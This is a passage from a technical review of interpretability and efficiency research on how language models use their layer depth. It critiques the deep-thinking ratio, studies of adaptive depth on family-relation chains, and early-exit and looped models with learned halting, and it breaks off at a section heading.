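Chen and colleagues compare DTR with length but don't test what DTR adds once length is known. They could test this with the answers they already have by comparing the DTR of right and wrong answers that address the same question and are similar in length. An AUROC clearly above 0.5 would show that late settling helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones beyond what length alone can do.

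### Choosing answers after 50 tokens

A second experiment comes closer to this test, because it compares answers to the same question. A common way to make a model more accurate is majority voting, which means sampling many answers and taking the most frequent one. Chen and colleagues propose a cheaper version, Think@n:

1. Start 48 answers to the same question and stop each after 50 tokens.
2. Compute the DTR of each of these openings.
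3. Finish the 24 answers with the highest DTR and abandon the rest.
4. Take a majority vote among the 24.

They compared this with a vote among all 48 answers, a vote among the 24 shortest, and a vote among the 24 with the highest self-certainty over the same 50 tokens. The figures are percentages of questions answered correctly, averaged over ten trials:

| Model and benchmark | All 48 | Shortest 24 | Self-certainty | Think@n |
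|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 92.7 | 87.3 | 87.3 | 94.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2024 | 92.7 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 93.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 80.0 | 77.3 | 78.0 | 80.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA | 73.8 | 73.3 | 76.0 | 74.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 86.7 | 90.0 | 86.7 | 90.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 93.3 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 93.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, HMMT 2025 | 63.3 | 63.3 | 63.3 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, GPQA | 67.8 | 68.2 | 68.2 | 69.7 |

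Think@n beat the full vote in six of the eight cases and tied it in the other two. It also beat self-certainty in every case except GPQA with GPT-OSS-120B. It used about half as many tokens as the full vote (155,400 per problem instead of 307,600 for GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025).

The saving has little to do with DTR, since abandoning any 24 of the 48 answers after 50 tokens would save about half. A vote among 24 answers chosen at random would save as much, so comparing Think@n with it would show whether DTR picks a better half than chance. Chen and colleagues vary the number of answers in an appendix and find that Think@n's advantage over the full vote grows with that number, but they don't report results for a random half. The losses with self-certainty show that a poor choice of 24 can lower accuracy, so matching the full vote has some value.

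The gains are small. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so ten trials give 300 results, and the rise from 92.7 to 94.7 percent is six more correct answers. The baseline also differs between tables, without explanation. In the table that compares prefix lengths, the full vote scores 90.0 percent on the same benchmark with exactly the same compute. Measured against that score, the gain would more than double.

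Chen and colleagues might also have compared Think@n with a stronger competitor, DeepConf. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu and colleagues, 2026), whose protocol they follow, introduces this method, which discards low-confidence answers while the model is still writing them. DeepConf reached up to 99.9 percent on AIME 2025 when choosing among 512 answers, and cut the number of tokens by up to 84.7 percent. These figures can't be compared directly with Think@n's because DeepConf chose from a larger pool, but both methods could run on the same 48 answers.

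### What the opening can reveal

GPT-OSS-120B's answers on AIME 2025 averaged about 6,400 tokens, so a 50-token prefix covers less than 1 percent of an answer. In both printed answers to the rectangle problem, the model uses those tokens to repeat what the problem says about the two circles. It has not calculated anything yet, so DTR at that point can't be measuring the effort of solving the problem.

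A sample of 50 tokens is also very small. The DTR of the opening can only change in steps of 2 percentage points, so many of the 48 answers will tie. If the opening were a random sample of the whole answer and the true DTR were 19 percent, the value from 50 tokens would typically be off by 5 or 6 points, about as much as the difference in DTR between the two printed answers. The better answer would have the higher measured DTR only about three times in four. The opening isn't a random sample, so it probably predicts the DTR of the whole answer even less well.

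If DTR measured effort on the problem, we would expect longer prefixes to work better. They didn't:

| Prefix used for DTR | Accuracy, AIME 2025 | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 94.7% | 155,400 |
| 100 | 92.0% | 154,100 |
| 500 | 92.7% | 153,200 |
| 1,000 | 92.7% | 177,400 |
| 2,000 | 92.0% | 198,800 |
| Whole answer | 94.0% | 307,600 |

Chen and colleagues chose the 50-token prefix because it did best on AIME 2025, then used it in the main comparison, which includes AIME 2025. That favours Think@n on this benchmark. With any of the four prefixes from 100 to 2,000 tokens, it would have matched the full vote's 92.7 percent or scored slightly below it. The choice of prefix can't explain the results on the other three benchmarks.

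Other work on early signs of success finds that more text helps. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) used a model's uncertainty to predict whether it would solve school-level word problems. The AUROC was up to 0.801 at the 300th token and kept rising with more of the answer. *Cut Your Losses! Learning to Prune Paths Early for Efficient Parallel Reasoning* (2026), which trains a method to abandon weak answers, uses about the first quarter of each answer, or about 2,000 tokens for answers of 8,650 and 3,000 for answers of 12,000.

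The token counts rule out one simple explanation for Think@n's success, that it picks short answers. The 24 abandoned openings used 24 × 50 = 1,200 of its 155,400 tokens, which leaves 154,200 for the answers it kept. Half of the full vote's total is 153,800, so the kept answers were about average in length. The same calculation gives a difference of at most about 2 percent in the other seven cases. With a 500-token prefix, the kept answers were about 8 percent shorter than average, yet accuracy was lower than with 50 tokens.

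So the opening may contain a real signal that has little to do with length or effort and could instead reflect the model's approach to the problem. In the correct answer to the rectangle problem, the second sentence is a plan to define coordinates, while the wrong answer begins by restating the set-up and gets the distances wrong on its first attempt. Openings in which the model commits to a method might contain more late-settling tokens and also lead to the right answer more often.

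To test this, the model could complete the openings with the highest and lowest DTR many times each. If accuracy differed between the two sets, the openings themselves would affect accuracy. Researchers could then check whether the proportion of common words in an opening, which needs no layer-by-layer readout, predicts accuracy equally well.

### Other thresholds and other reasoning levels

Chen and colleagues tested their two parameters only on GPT-OSS-20B at its high reasoning level on GPQA. Accuracy rose less clearly with DTR at a distance threshold of 0.25 than at 0.5 or 0.75. In the earlier example, where the model ends up certain of one word, a middle layer must give that word a probability of at least about 58, 29 or 10 percent, respectively, to count as settled. So the measure worked better when it counted only tokens whose final word was still quite improbable late in the stack.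 This makes sense if small late changes, such as recalibration, have little to do with getting the answer right.

Moving the start of the deep region from 80 to 95 percent of the layers changed the size of DTR but left the trend positive. The paper says at one point that a lower starting point narrows the deep region, but by the definition it adds layers and can only raise DTR. The main correlation for the case tested here was 0.962, one of the highest of the 32. Success there doesn't show that the parameters suit GPT-OSS-20B at medium, where the correlation on AIME 2025 was only 0.161.

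GPT-OSS has a setting that tells the model how much to reason. It changes only the system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the conversation, and not the model's learned numbers. On both AIME 2025 and GPQA, GPT-OSS-120B was more accurate at higher reasoning levels but had a lower DTR. This result, reported in an appendix, is the hardest to reconcile with DTR as a measure of effort. It also reverses the pattern within a single level, where answers with a higher DTR tend to be more accurate.

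Chen and colleagues suggest that at a high reasoning level the model moves computation from depth to length, writing out more steps so that each token needs less revision in the late layers. This fits the earlier example of a long sum, where writing out each column leaves little to work out for the final digits. They also point out that a longer answer increases the number that DTR divides by, but DTR falls only if the added tokens settle late less often than the others. If an answer doubles in length and the added tokens settle late just as often, DTR stays the same.

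Even if this explanation is right, DTR doesn't measure total effort, because telling the model to think harder lowers DTR. Chen and colleagues warn that DTR may not be comparable across models or modes, but the problem could also arise within one mode. If a model wrote out more steps in one of two answers to the same question, that answer would have the lower DTR even if the model did more work on it overall.

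### Later versions

In *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning*, the first follow-up to look closely at the measure, Yauw, Kou and Yang (2026) report that DTR flags so many tokens that it can't single out the important ones by itself. They kept the threshold of 0.5 and the 85 percent mark but required tokens to stay settled, and they normalised each vector before reading it. Their formula doesn't specify the base of the logarithm either, so their 0.5 may not be the same threshold. They ran three smaller models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on 200 problems each in mathematics, code, logic and common sense.

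To narrow the selection, Yauw and colleagues looked for tokens whose final-layer vectors have an unusually strong statistical link with the correct answer. The predictions for 63 to 94 percent of these tokens settled late, depending on the model and the type of problem. They conclude that tokens important for reasoning take more computation.

That conclusion needs a comparison with ordinary tokens. If 80 percent of all the tokens in an answer settle late, about 80 percent of a random selection will too, so an overlap of 80 percent would not support the conclusion. Yauw and colleagues say that late settling is very common under their rule, so the overlap may be no higher than chance. Reporting the share of all tokens that settle late next to each overlap would show whether the overlap exceeds chance.

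In *GDTR*, Cho, Kang and colleagues apply settling depth to Evo 2 7B, a model trained on DNA sequences instead of text. They record the layer at which the vector for each DNA letter stabilises. Splice sites, where a cell cuts and rejoins the copy of a gene, have an important function, and their letters settled about two layers earlier than letters in the surrounding regions.

Unlike Chen and colleagues, Cho and colleagues also tested the effect of changing the input. Altering the two letters that mark the start of a splice site moved settling to later layers. Shuffling the surrounding sequence while keeping the mark intact made the mark settle 3.18 layers earlier. They take this to mean that recognising the mark and fitting it into its surroundings are separate processes. They present settling depth as a way to find the layer at which a pattern becomes stable, which is a more modest claim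 than measuring effort.

A similar experiment on language models could use sums that differ only in their carries. None of these follow-ups repeats Chen and colleagues' comparison of DTR with accuracy, so the original experiment is still the only evidence for the reported correlations.

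## Whether harder inputs use more layers

All these measures assume that a model relies on more of its layers when the input is harder. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) call this adaptive depth use in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*. Every layer runs for every token, so relying on more layers means that more of them contribute to the answer. If a model solves easy and hard questions in the same range of layers, any difference between the confidence curves for easy and hard questions must have another cause.

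The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) confirms that the number of layers limits how many steps a model can perform without writing them out. This is a good reason to expect models to use more layers on harder inputs, but a limit on the hardest questions doesn't mean that the model finishes easy ones sooner.

The extra depth may also be small. In a chain of family relations such as "the brother of the son of the sister of", a model can combine neighbouring links in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. Two links take one round of combining, and ten links take four. If each round takes one or two layers, the longer chain needs three to six more layers, which is easy to miss in a large model.

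### Layers that later tokens depend on

The main evidence against adaptive depth use comes from *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* by Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025). They first ran Llama 3.1 70B on ten GSM8K problems and compared the length of each layer's update with that of the residual stream. The relative size of the updates dropped sharply around the middle layers and grew again only in the last few. At about the same point as the drop, the updates changed from mostly cancelling what the residual stream already held to strengthening it.

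They then skipped one layer at a time and recorded how much the updates of later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the second half changed the current prediction but had little effect on the layers above it. In another version, they skipped the layer only up to a chosen token and measured the effect only on the tokens after it. Skipping most layers in the second half then had almost no effect. Csordás and colleagues conclude that these layers mainly refine the current prediction and don't compute intermediate results that the model uses again.

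To compare easy and hard questions, they turned the effects on later tokens into a depth score:

d = Σ l · e_l / Σ e_l,

where e_l is the effect of skipping layer l. If four layers have effects of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the score is 2. If all four have the same effect, it is 2.5. They calculated it for the five difficulty levels of MATH and for MQuAKE, a set of questions that chain two to four facts, with 20 questions per level. The score did not rise with difficulty on either dataset.

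In a second test, on single prompts, Csordás and colleagues replaced one token's vector at one layer with an average vector and checked whether the answer changed. If a model worked through a sum from left to right, the later numbers should stay important up to deeper layers. In the Llama models, all the numbers mattered about equally until the middle of the stack and hardly at all after that. The Qwen 3 models used more layers, but the layer count was again about the same for every step.

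This is good evidence that the models don't work through a problem one step per group of layers, but weaker evidence about the token that gives the answer. The depth score counts only effects on later tokens, so it wouldn't change if a model used ten extra layers to choose the answer token and nothing afterwards depended on that work. A confidence trajectory does describe that work. The samples are also small. With 20 questions per level, two levels would have to differ by about 0.64 standard deviations for the difference to be significant at the 5 percent level.

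### Three datasets and twelve models

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended this work to 12 models based on Qwen2.5, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They used HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation of an everyday text), GSM8K and AIME 2024. For each model and dataset, they located the change from computing to refining in three ways:

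- the layer where the average cosine between updates and the residual stream turns from negative to positive
- the layer where the KL divergence between the logit lens and the final prediction falls below half its maximum
- the layer where the five leading tokens of the logit lens first overlap with the final five by more than 0.3

Averaging their results over the models gives these depths, as percentages of the stack:

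| Criterion | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine turns positive | 62 | 66 | 66 |
| KL divergence halves | 87 | 87 | 89 |
| Top-five overlap exceeds 0.3 | 93 | 92 | 92 |

The KL row leaves out a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output because its value jumps from layer 20 on HellaSwag to layer 1 on GSM8K, then to layer 24 on AIME. Hu, Zhou and Zhang acknowledge that their criteria are somewhat unstable, especially the two based on the logit lens.

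They conclude that depth doesn't adapt to difficulty. The averages mostly support this, since school word problems and competition problems differ by 2 points at most. Under the cosine criterion, however, the change came one to four layers later on AIME than on HellaSwag in seven models and earlier in none, which weakly suggests the opposite. GSM8K shows the same average shift, so the delay may come from the change from everyday text to mathematics rather than from difficulty.

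Hu, Zhou and Zhang also found that models trained to write long chains of reasoning show no increase in depth over the models they came from. They attribute these models' better reasoning to longer text rather than deeper processing of each token. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding that the deep-thinking ratio falls when GPT-OSS reasons at greater length.

### Right and wrong answers

In *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025) tracked confidence itself, which brought them closer to the effort measures. They tested five models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions from 11 datasets. They used the tuned lens to read out the probabilities of the answer letters at every layer, and averaged the trajectories separately for questions the model got right and wrong.

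Confidence in the final answer jumped at about the same layers for right and wrong answers, but after the jump it stayed lower for wrong ones. Kim and colleagues conclude that models commit to an answer at certain layers, largely regardless of how uncertain they are.

Their correlations make that conclusion look a little too strong. Prediction depth was greater for wrong answers in 81 of 85 combinations of model and dataset (some datasets appear in several versions). The correlation between depth and wrong answers was above 0.3 in 27 of them and reached 0.484. If half the answers are wrong, a correlation of 0.3 means wrong answers settle about 0.63 standard deviations later on average. This modest difference could matter for a measure that averages over many questions.

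Kim and colleagues also found that the gap was larger on datasets where a model did better, a trend that was significant in two models and narrowly missed significance in a third. They suggest that more competent models may adapt their depth more. A simpler explanation is that the gap can only appear on datasets where the model does better than chance. If its right answers are all due to chance, there is no reason for them to settle earlier than the wrong ones.

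Wrong answers are also a poor stand-in for hard questions, since a model that lacks a fact can fail without much computation.

### Chains of family relations

Curth and colleagues built a cleaner test from CLUTRR, a program that generates short family stories. Each sentence except the last gives one relation, and the model has to complete the last with the relation between two people in the story. For example, in a story with two links, or hops, Michael has a son called John, John has a sister named Elizabeth, and the story ends "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's", which the model should continue with "daughter". The researchers generated 100 stories for each length from 2 to 10 hops, without any distracting facts.

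The answer is always one of 14 single-token words, such as "niece" or "grandfather". The model can't write out intermediate steps, so any composition has to happen inside its layers. The simple sentence form and the set of possible answers are the same at every length.

They applied the logit lens at the last token of the story in models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama families, with up to 14 billion parameters. Family words became highly probable about two-thirds of the way through the layers. In most of the smaller models, accuracy began to rise at the same layer for every story length. In some larger models (Phi-4-Reasoning, Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B), it began to rise several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones.

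Adaptive depth use predicts this pattern, but part of it may come from the lower accuracy on long chains. Suppose that by its last layer a model solves 80 percent of the short chains and 20 percent of the long ones, and that accuracy rises over the same layers for both. Accuracy on the long chains will still reach 10 percent at a later layer. Comparing only the stories that the model answers correctly at the last layer would remove this problem.

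At intermediate layers, Phi-4-Reasoning gave the right answer to up to half of the 10-hop stories, but at the last layer it did so for only 10 percent, and its top token was often a blank line to fill in. Curth and colleagues suspect that the model needed a different prompt format. When a story ends with the blank line as the top token, the settling depth would be the layer where the blank line took the top spot, however early the model had worked out the relation.

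### Following one word through the stack

The logit lens shows when an answer becomes readable. To find out when the model brings together the facts behind it, Curth and colleagues used causal patching, which copies a single vector from one run of the model into another:

1. Take a story and change one relation, for example from "brother" to "father", so that the correct answer changes from "brother" to "uncle".
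2. Run the model on both versions and save the vector of every token at every layer.
3. Run the changed story again, but at one layer replace one token's vector with the one from the original story.
4. Let the remaining layers run and check how far the prediction moves back towards the original answer.

They express the result as a recovery score. If D is the score of the original answer before softmax minus that of the new answer, then

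recovery = (D_patched − D_changed) / (D_original − D_changed),

with negative values set to 0. If D is 4 for the original story, −2 for the changed one and 1 after patching, the recovery is 3/6, or 50 percent.

Patching the changed word before the first layer fully restores the original answer. The score falls at deeper layers because later tokens have already picked up information from the changed word. At the story's last token, the score starts near 0 and rises once the information about the relation reaches that token. Between the fall and the rise, the information is spread over other tokens or still moving to the last one.

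When the story was longer, the score at the changed word fell earlier in most of the pretrained models, and the score at the last token rose earlier on average. So the models seem to use more layers to combine facts from a longer chain, but they start sooner, which leaves more layers for refining the answer.

One weakness is that the original stories in the main version contain only brothers and sisters, so the answer is "brother" or "sister" however long the chain is, and a longer story adds little reasoning. Curth and colleagues therefore repeated the test with more varied relations. The fall at the changed word appeared again, but the rise at the last token did not. The samples are also small, with at most 30 stories per setting, because patching takes many runs. Testing one changed word in a 60-token story on a 32-layer model takes 1,920.

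### Light and full fine-tuning

Curth and colleagues then used two methods to fine-tune GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories. The lighter method, LoRA, leaves the original matrices unchanged and adds small trainable corrections to the attention matrices. In GPT-2 XL, each correction has about 1.3 percent as many numbers as the matrix it modifies. Full fine-tuning changes every parameter. With both methods, the researchers trained the models only on the answer word. They also replaced the names with labels such as "Person3" to stop the models from memorising families.

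| | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| New stories of 2–10 hops | solved | solved |
| Stories of 11–15 hops | solved about as well | accuracy falls |
| Logit lens | answers appear at similar depths for all lengths | answers to longer chains appear later, especially in larger models |
| Patching | more layers combine facts in longer chains | the same, with far more of the stack involved |
| General language ability | mostly kept, except in small Pythia models | lost |

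Full fine-tuning drastically reduced language ability. GPT-2 XL's perplexity, which is 2 to the power of the average surprisal in bits, rose from 14.2 to over 1,000 on Wikipedia text. With LoRA, it rose only to 14.5.

The clearest evidence of adaptive depth use therefore comes from models that can no longer do anything but the task they were fine-tuned on. It shows that the architecture allows adaptive depth use, but not that ordinary language models have it. Curth and colleagues suggest that having to model general text occupies some layers, such as the early ones that combine tokens into words. They also suspect that the fully fine-tuned models did worse on the longest stories because these models already used their full depth on stories of the lengths they were trained on.

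Csordás and colleagues saw a similar contrast. In small models trained from scratch on arithmetic, later steps of a calculation used deeper layers, though they judged this by eye from four examples. When they fine-tuned all the parameters of Llama 3.2 3B on arithmetic, the effect was marginal. This seems to conflict with what Curth and colleagues found after full fine-tuning, but they used a learning rate ten times as high and trained only on the answer word, so their models probably changed much more.

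Adding layers to a model during training can change how it uses its depth. In *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on the same text, some at full depth from the start and others by repeatedly inserting new layers in the middle. On a task that required tracking the values of variables, the model trained at full depth came close to its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models kept improving up to the last layer. The grown models also had higher depth scores. So how late a model's predictions settle depends partly on how it was trained, as Baldock and colleagues' experiment with image classifiers had suggested.

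### Why the studies disagree

Curth and colleagues suspect that averaging hid the effect in Hu, Zhou and Zhang's study. Most tokens in a long solution are connecting words or copied numbers, which may be no harder in a difficult problem than in an easy one. If 5 tokens out of 100 settle ten layers later, the average rises by only half a layer.

The layer at which a model's final choice emerges varies a lot from token to token. Gupta and colleagues used the tuned lens to find the layer where that choice first ranked top. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, which have 32 layers each, this happened around layer 5 for words such as "the" and around layer 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives. Early guesses favour common words, which accounts for some of this gap. Facts with several tokens are more convincing evidence that harder predictions use more layers. When Pythia-6.9B recalled a three-token answer,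 the first token ranked top around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. The later tokens are easier to predict because the earlier ones narrow the options, as "New York" does for "City".

Gupta and colleagues call this complexity-driven depth use. It is consistent with the flat results for whole datasets, because a hard problem doesn't necessarily contain a larger share of late tokens.

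The studies also define difficulty loosely. HellaSwag and AIME differ in subject, format and length as well as in difficulty. The levels in MATH reflect how hard a problem is for people, and a problem can be hard because the right approach is hard to find, even if each line of the solution is simple. The number of hops is a better measure, but only if the model works through the hops in sequence.

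In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) give reason to doubt that harder inputs use more layers. They examined MQuAKE questions that GPT-J and Llama3-8B answered correctly. To see what a vector from an intermediate layer contained, they inserted it into a different prompt and let the model continue the text. In Llama3-8B, the answer to a two-hop question first became readable at the last token around layer 10 on average. For four-hop questions, the answer became readable there around layer 4, before the first intermediate fact became readable at the token naming the question's subject (between layers 5 and 6).

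An answer can evidently be readable well before the model has combined the facts that justify it, so its first appearance need not mark the end of the reasoning. If it did, four-hop questions would seem easier than two-hop ones, because their answers can appear in earlier layers. Liu and colleagues argue that early layers recall many loosely related facts, including the answer, and that later attention layers pick out the right one. The layer where the answer first appears is also a noisy measure. In GPT-J, its average went from 8 to 5 and then up to 9 as the number of hops rose from two to four. The four-hop questions that a model gets right may also be ones with a shortcut, such as an answer that is common for that kind of question.

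The remaining source of disagreement is the difference between the layers a model uses and the layers it needs. In *Skip a Layer or Loop It?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) searched for a route through the layers for each mathematics question, letting the model skip some layers and repeat others. They found a shorter route that still gave the right answer for 71.9 percent of the questions the models already answered correctly. In three of the four models, harder questions more often required skipping or repeating layers. In a follow-up, *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026), the need for repeated layers rose with difficulty in five of six models, but at every level of difficulty, most of the questions Qwen3-8B solved had a shorter route.

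A model may use the same depth for every question even though the questions need different depths. At the hardest difficulty level, Li and colleagues' search for better routes through the layers raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B from 1.3 to 41.8 percent. But the search had access to the correct answers, so some of the routes may have succeeded by luck. Li and colleagues could check for this by testing whether a route still works when they reword the question.

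### What each possibility means for a confidence curve

If depth use is fixed, the confidence curves of easy and hard inputs should rise at the same layers and differ mainly in how high they end. Kim and colleagues found roughly this pattern for right and wrong answers. Suppose confidence jumps after layer 20 of 32 for two answers, to 0.9 for one and 0.6 for the other. Over the last 12 layers, the area between the curve and full confidence is 1.2 for the first and 4.8 for the second. The second answer seems to take four times the effort, although confidence jumped at the same layer for both. HyperLens's separation of easy and hard datasets could arise this way. Measuring the gap to each curve's final confidence instead of to 1 would give zero for both answers over those 12 layers. Applying the same change to HyperLens's datasets would show how much of their separation remains.

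Patching results suggest that pretrained models handle harder inputs by starting to combine facts earlier. If so, a confidence-based measure will probably miss the extra work, which happens in layers where the next-token readout is still flat. The answer may settle no later than before, and the measure could even fall if starting earlier leaves more layers for refining the answer.

Late settling reflects adaptive depth use only when a model settles later on harder inputs. The fully fine-tuned models do this, and some of the larger pretrained models may do it on family chains. Detecting the delay requires measuring at the token where the model gives its answer, because averaging over the whole text would shrink a delay of several layers to almost nothing.

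## Comparison with models whose computation really varies

A standard transformer runs all its layers even for a token whose prediction settled early. Some models can stop early on a token, and others can pass it through the same layers a variable number of times. With these models, researchers can stop the computation where confidence looks high enough and measure how much worse the model's predictions get.

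### Stopping once a prediction looks safe

In early exit, a model writes its next token from a middle layer if a rule is met and skips the layers above it. Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, built this into T5, which has an encoder that reads the input and an eight-layer decoder that writes the output. They trained every decoder layer to predict the next token, with more weight on later layers. After each layer, the model computes a score and stops if the score reaches a threshold. They tried three scores:

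- the gap between the probabilities of the two leading tokens
- the cosine similarity between the vectors before and after the layer
- the output of a small linear classifier, trained to predict whether this layer's top token is the same as the last layer's

The first rule amounts to drawing a horizontal line across a confidence trajectory and stopping where the curve crosses it. Schuster and colleagues chose the height of the line by how far the finished text may differ from the full model's:

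1. Choose a tolerance δ for the average difference, on a scale from 0 to 1, and start with a strict threshold.
2. Run n sample prompts with and without early exit, measure the average difference Ê, and compute p = exp(−2n(δ − Ê)²). If Ê is above δ, p is 1.
3. If p is at most 0.05, try a slightly lower threshold. Otherwise, keep the last one that passed.

With 1,000 prompts and a tolerance δ of 0.25, a threshold passes if the measured difference is at most 0.21, though the bound used in practice was somewhat tighter. The procedure guarantees, with 95 percent probability, that the average difference on new prompts of the same kind stays within δ. The guarantee doesn't cover single tokens, which may well change.

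For comparison, Schuster and colleagues also ran an oracle that knows the full model's choice and stops at the first layer that agrees with it. These are the average numbers of decoder layers per token, out of eight, at a tolerance of 0.25:

| Task | Probability gap | Similarity | Classifier | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising news | 2.62 | 7.97 | 4.51 | 1.5 |
| Translating into French | 1.76 | 2.84 | 2.97 | 1.3 |
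| Answering questions | 1.03 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 1.2 |

On summaries, the oracle lost almost no quality, scoring 38.24 instead of 38.32 for overlap with reference summaries. The gap rule used over a layer more than the oracle, and at a tolerance of 0.1 it used 5.73 layers. So the model often reached its final word well before its confidence in that word was high, and a measure based on confidence would overestimate the layers it needed. On questions, the gap rule stopped earlier than the oracle, which is possible only because the tolerance allows some answers to change. The layer at which a token stops thus depends on the tolerance as well as the token.

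Running fewer layers didn't always reduce computation either. On summaries, the gap rule at a tolerance of 0.25 ran about a third of the layers but took about twice as many FLOPs as the full decoder, because every check requires multiplying by the output matrix. Generation was still an estimated 2.57 times as fast, since the next layer can start while the check is running.

The oracle counts a layer as sufficient only if it gives the same top word as the full model. Jerry Kaplan uses a looser standard and accepts an early token if it is among the likely ones from which the full model would have sampled. For a coin toss, "heads" and "tails" would both pass, so a swap between them in the final layers wouldn't count as a need for more layers.

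Agreement with the final output is also the wrong standard if an earlier output was better. Kaya, Hong and Dumitras studied this in image classifiers in *Shallow-Deep Networks* (2018). They say a network overthinks an image if one of its internal classifiers already gives the right label. The extra layers are wasteful if the label stays right and destructive if they replace it with a wrong one, as happened with some of Baldock and colleagues' ostriches. In the destructive case, a settling depth counts the layers the network takes to reach its wrong final label, not the smaller number it needed to reach the right one.

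### Learning when to stop

Alex Graves had proposed in 2016, in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, that a network should learn for itself when to stop. After each step n on the same input, a small unit outputs a halting score hₙ between 0 and 1. The network stops at the first step N where

h₁ + h₂ + … + h_N ≥ 1 − ε,

with ε a small constant. The output is an average of the states from all the steps, weighted by their halting scores, except that the last state gets the remainder R = 1 − (h₁ + … + h_{N−1}). If the scores are 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, the network stops after four steps, and the last state gets a weight of 0.2.

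To discourage extra steps, training adds a "ponder cost" to the loss. *Spatially Adaptive Computation Time for Residual Networks* (2016) gives this cost as τ(N + R), where τ is a constant. In the example, it is 4.2τ. Raising τ makes the network stop sooner on all inputs, so its step count reflects how training balanced prediction error against the ponder cost, not the least computation that would give the same prediction.

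Mishra, Padres and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs*, trace looped language models to the Universal Transformer of 2018, which reused one set of layers at every step and could give different tokens different numbers of steps. Current looped models still reuse layers, but many have dropped the variable number of steps. Loopie uses two passes for every token because, as *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) explains, each extra pass uses part of a fixed training budget. Nanbeige-4.2-3B also always uses two, and when Mishra and colleagues stopped it after one, its text became degenerate and its scores fell to zero. This doesn't show that every token needs both passes, since the model may not have been trained to produce output after the first.

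### How many steps tokens receive

Ouro, which Zhu and colleagues introduced in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), is the main released family with a learned stopping rule. Its 1.4-billion-parameter model passes each token through 24 layers up to four times, and its 2.6-billion-parameter model does the same with 48 layers. After pass t, an exit gate gives the probability λₜ of stopping there if the token hasn't stopped before. The probability of stopping exactly at pass t is then

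pₜ = λₜ(1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂)…(1 − λₜ₋₁),

with whatever remains going to the last pass. The token stops once the running total reaches a chosen threshold. Zhu and colleagues found that training tends to push all the probability to the last pass, so they added a term that favours an even spread. They hoped that the input's difficulty would then determine where each token stops.

Mishra and colleagues found that the number of passes varies little from token to token. Nearly all tokens stopped at pass 2 or 3, depending on the threshold, and most stopped at the same pass as the token before. In the reasoning versions, with a threshold of 0.3, practically all prompt tokens and about 80 percent of generated tokens stopped at pass 2.

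They blame the term that favours an even spread, because it applies to each token separately. If four tokens each stop with certainty at a different pass, Ouro's penalty is 2 bits per token, even though the four passes are used equally often. Mishra and colleagues instead apply the penalty to the average over all tokens, which makes it zero here. Small models trained this way varied much more in when they stopped. Commas and spaces tended to stop early, much as the depth-recurrent model stops processing spaces before words. The researchers checked whether stopping was linked to difficulty only by reading a few samples.

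Ouro's released code does the same amount of computation for every token, even where the gate varies. Pagadala (2026), in *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?*, points out that the code always runs all four passes and uses the gate only to choose which pass to read the prediction from. In this code, the exit step is therefore one more layer readout.

In other models, the number of steps that run can differ from the number the gate's probabilities imply. In *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, Wu, Heo and Tan (2026) trained looped models with up to eight passes. In a 370-million-parameter model, the stopping probabilities implied an average of 3.7 passes per token, but tokens ran for an average of 7.8 when the model stopped only after the cumulative probability reached 90 percent. A token with 18 percent of its probability on the last pass can have a low expected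 number of passes and still run all eight, because its cumulative probability is only 82 percent after the seventh.

Wu and colleagues trace this to training that scores only a weighted mixture of the passes. When they scored every pass and strongly favoured early stopping, a model of the same size averaged 2.8 passes per token at a lower threshold. But a server usually generates many texts at once, and each joint step continues until every token in it has stopped, so the computation used for an easy word can depend on how hard the words in other people's texts are. With 32 texts, the average rose to 4.4 passes.

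Token routing chooses each token's path in advance instead of waiting for a stopping signal. In *Mixture-of-Recursions* (2025), a router sets how many times each token passes through a shared block. Wu and colleagues note that such routers work within a budget fixed during training. If a router keeps to that budget, an easy page will use about as much computation as a hard one, and a token's step count can only show how much computation it needs relative to other tokens.

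Routing also depends on factors unrelated to the text. *Average-Depth Variable Execution via Request-Local Token Routing* (2026) reports that one router, SkipGPT, ran 80.75 percent of the model's modules before light fine-tuning and 97.44 percent after it. The fine-tuning did not change the router, but it changed the router's input vectors. Another system, FlexiDepth, skipped about 11 percent of the layers but took 1.9 percent longer per token than running them all.

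### Whether step counts follow difficulty

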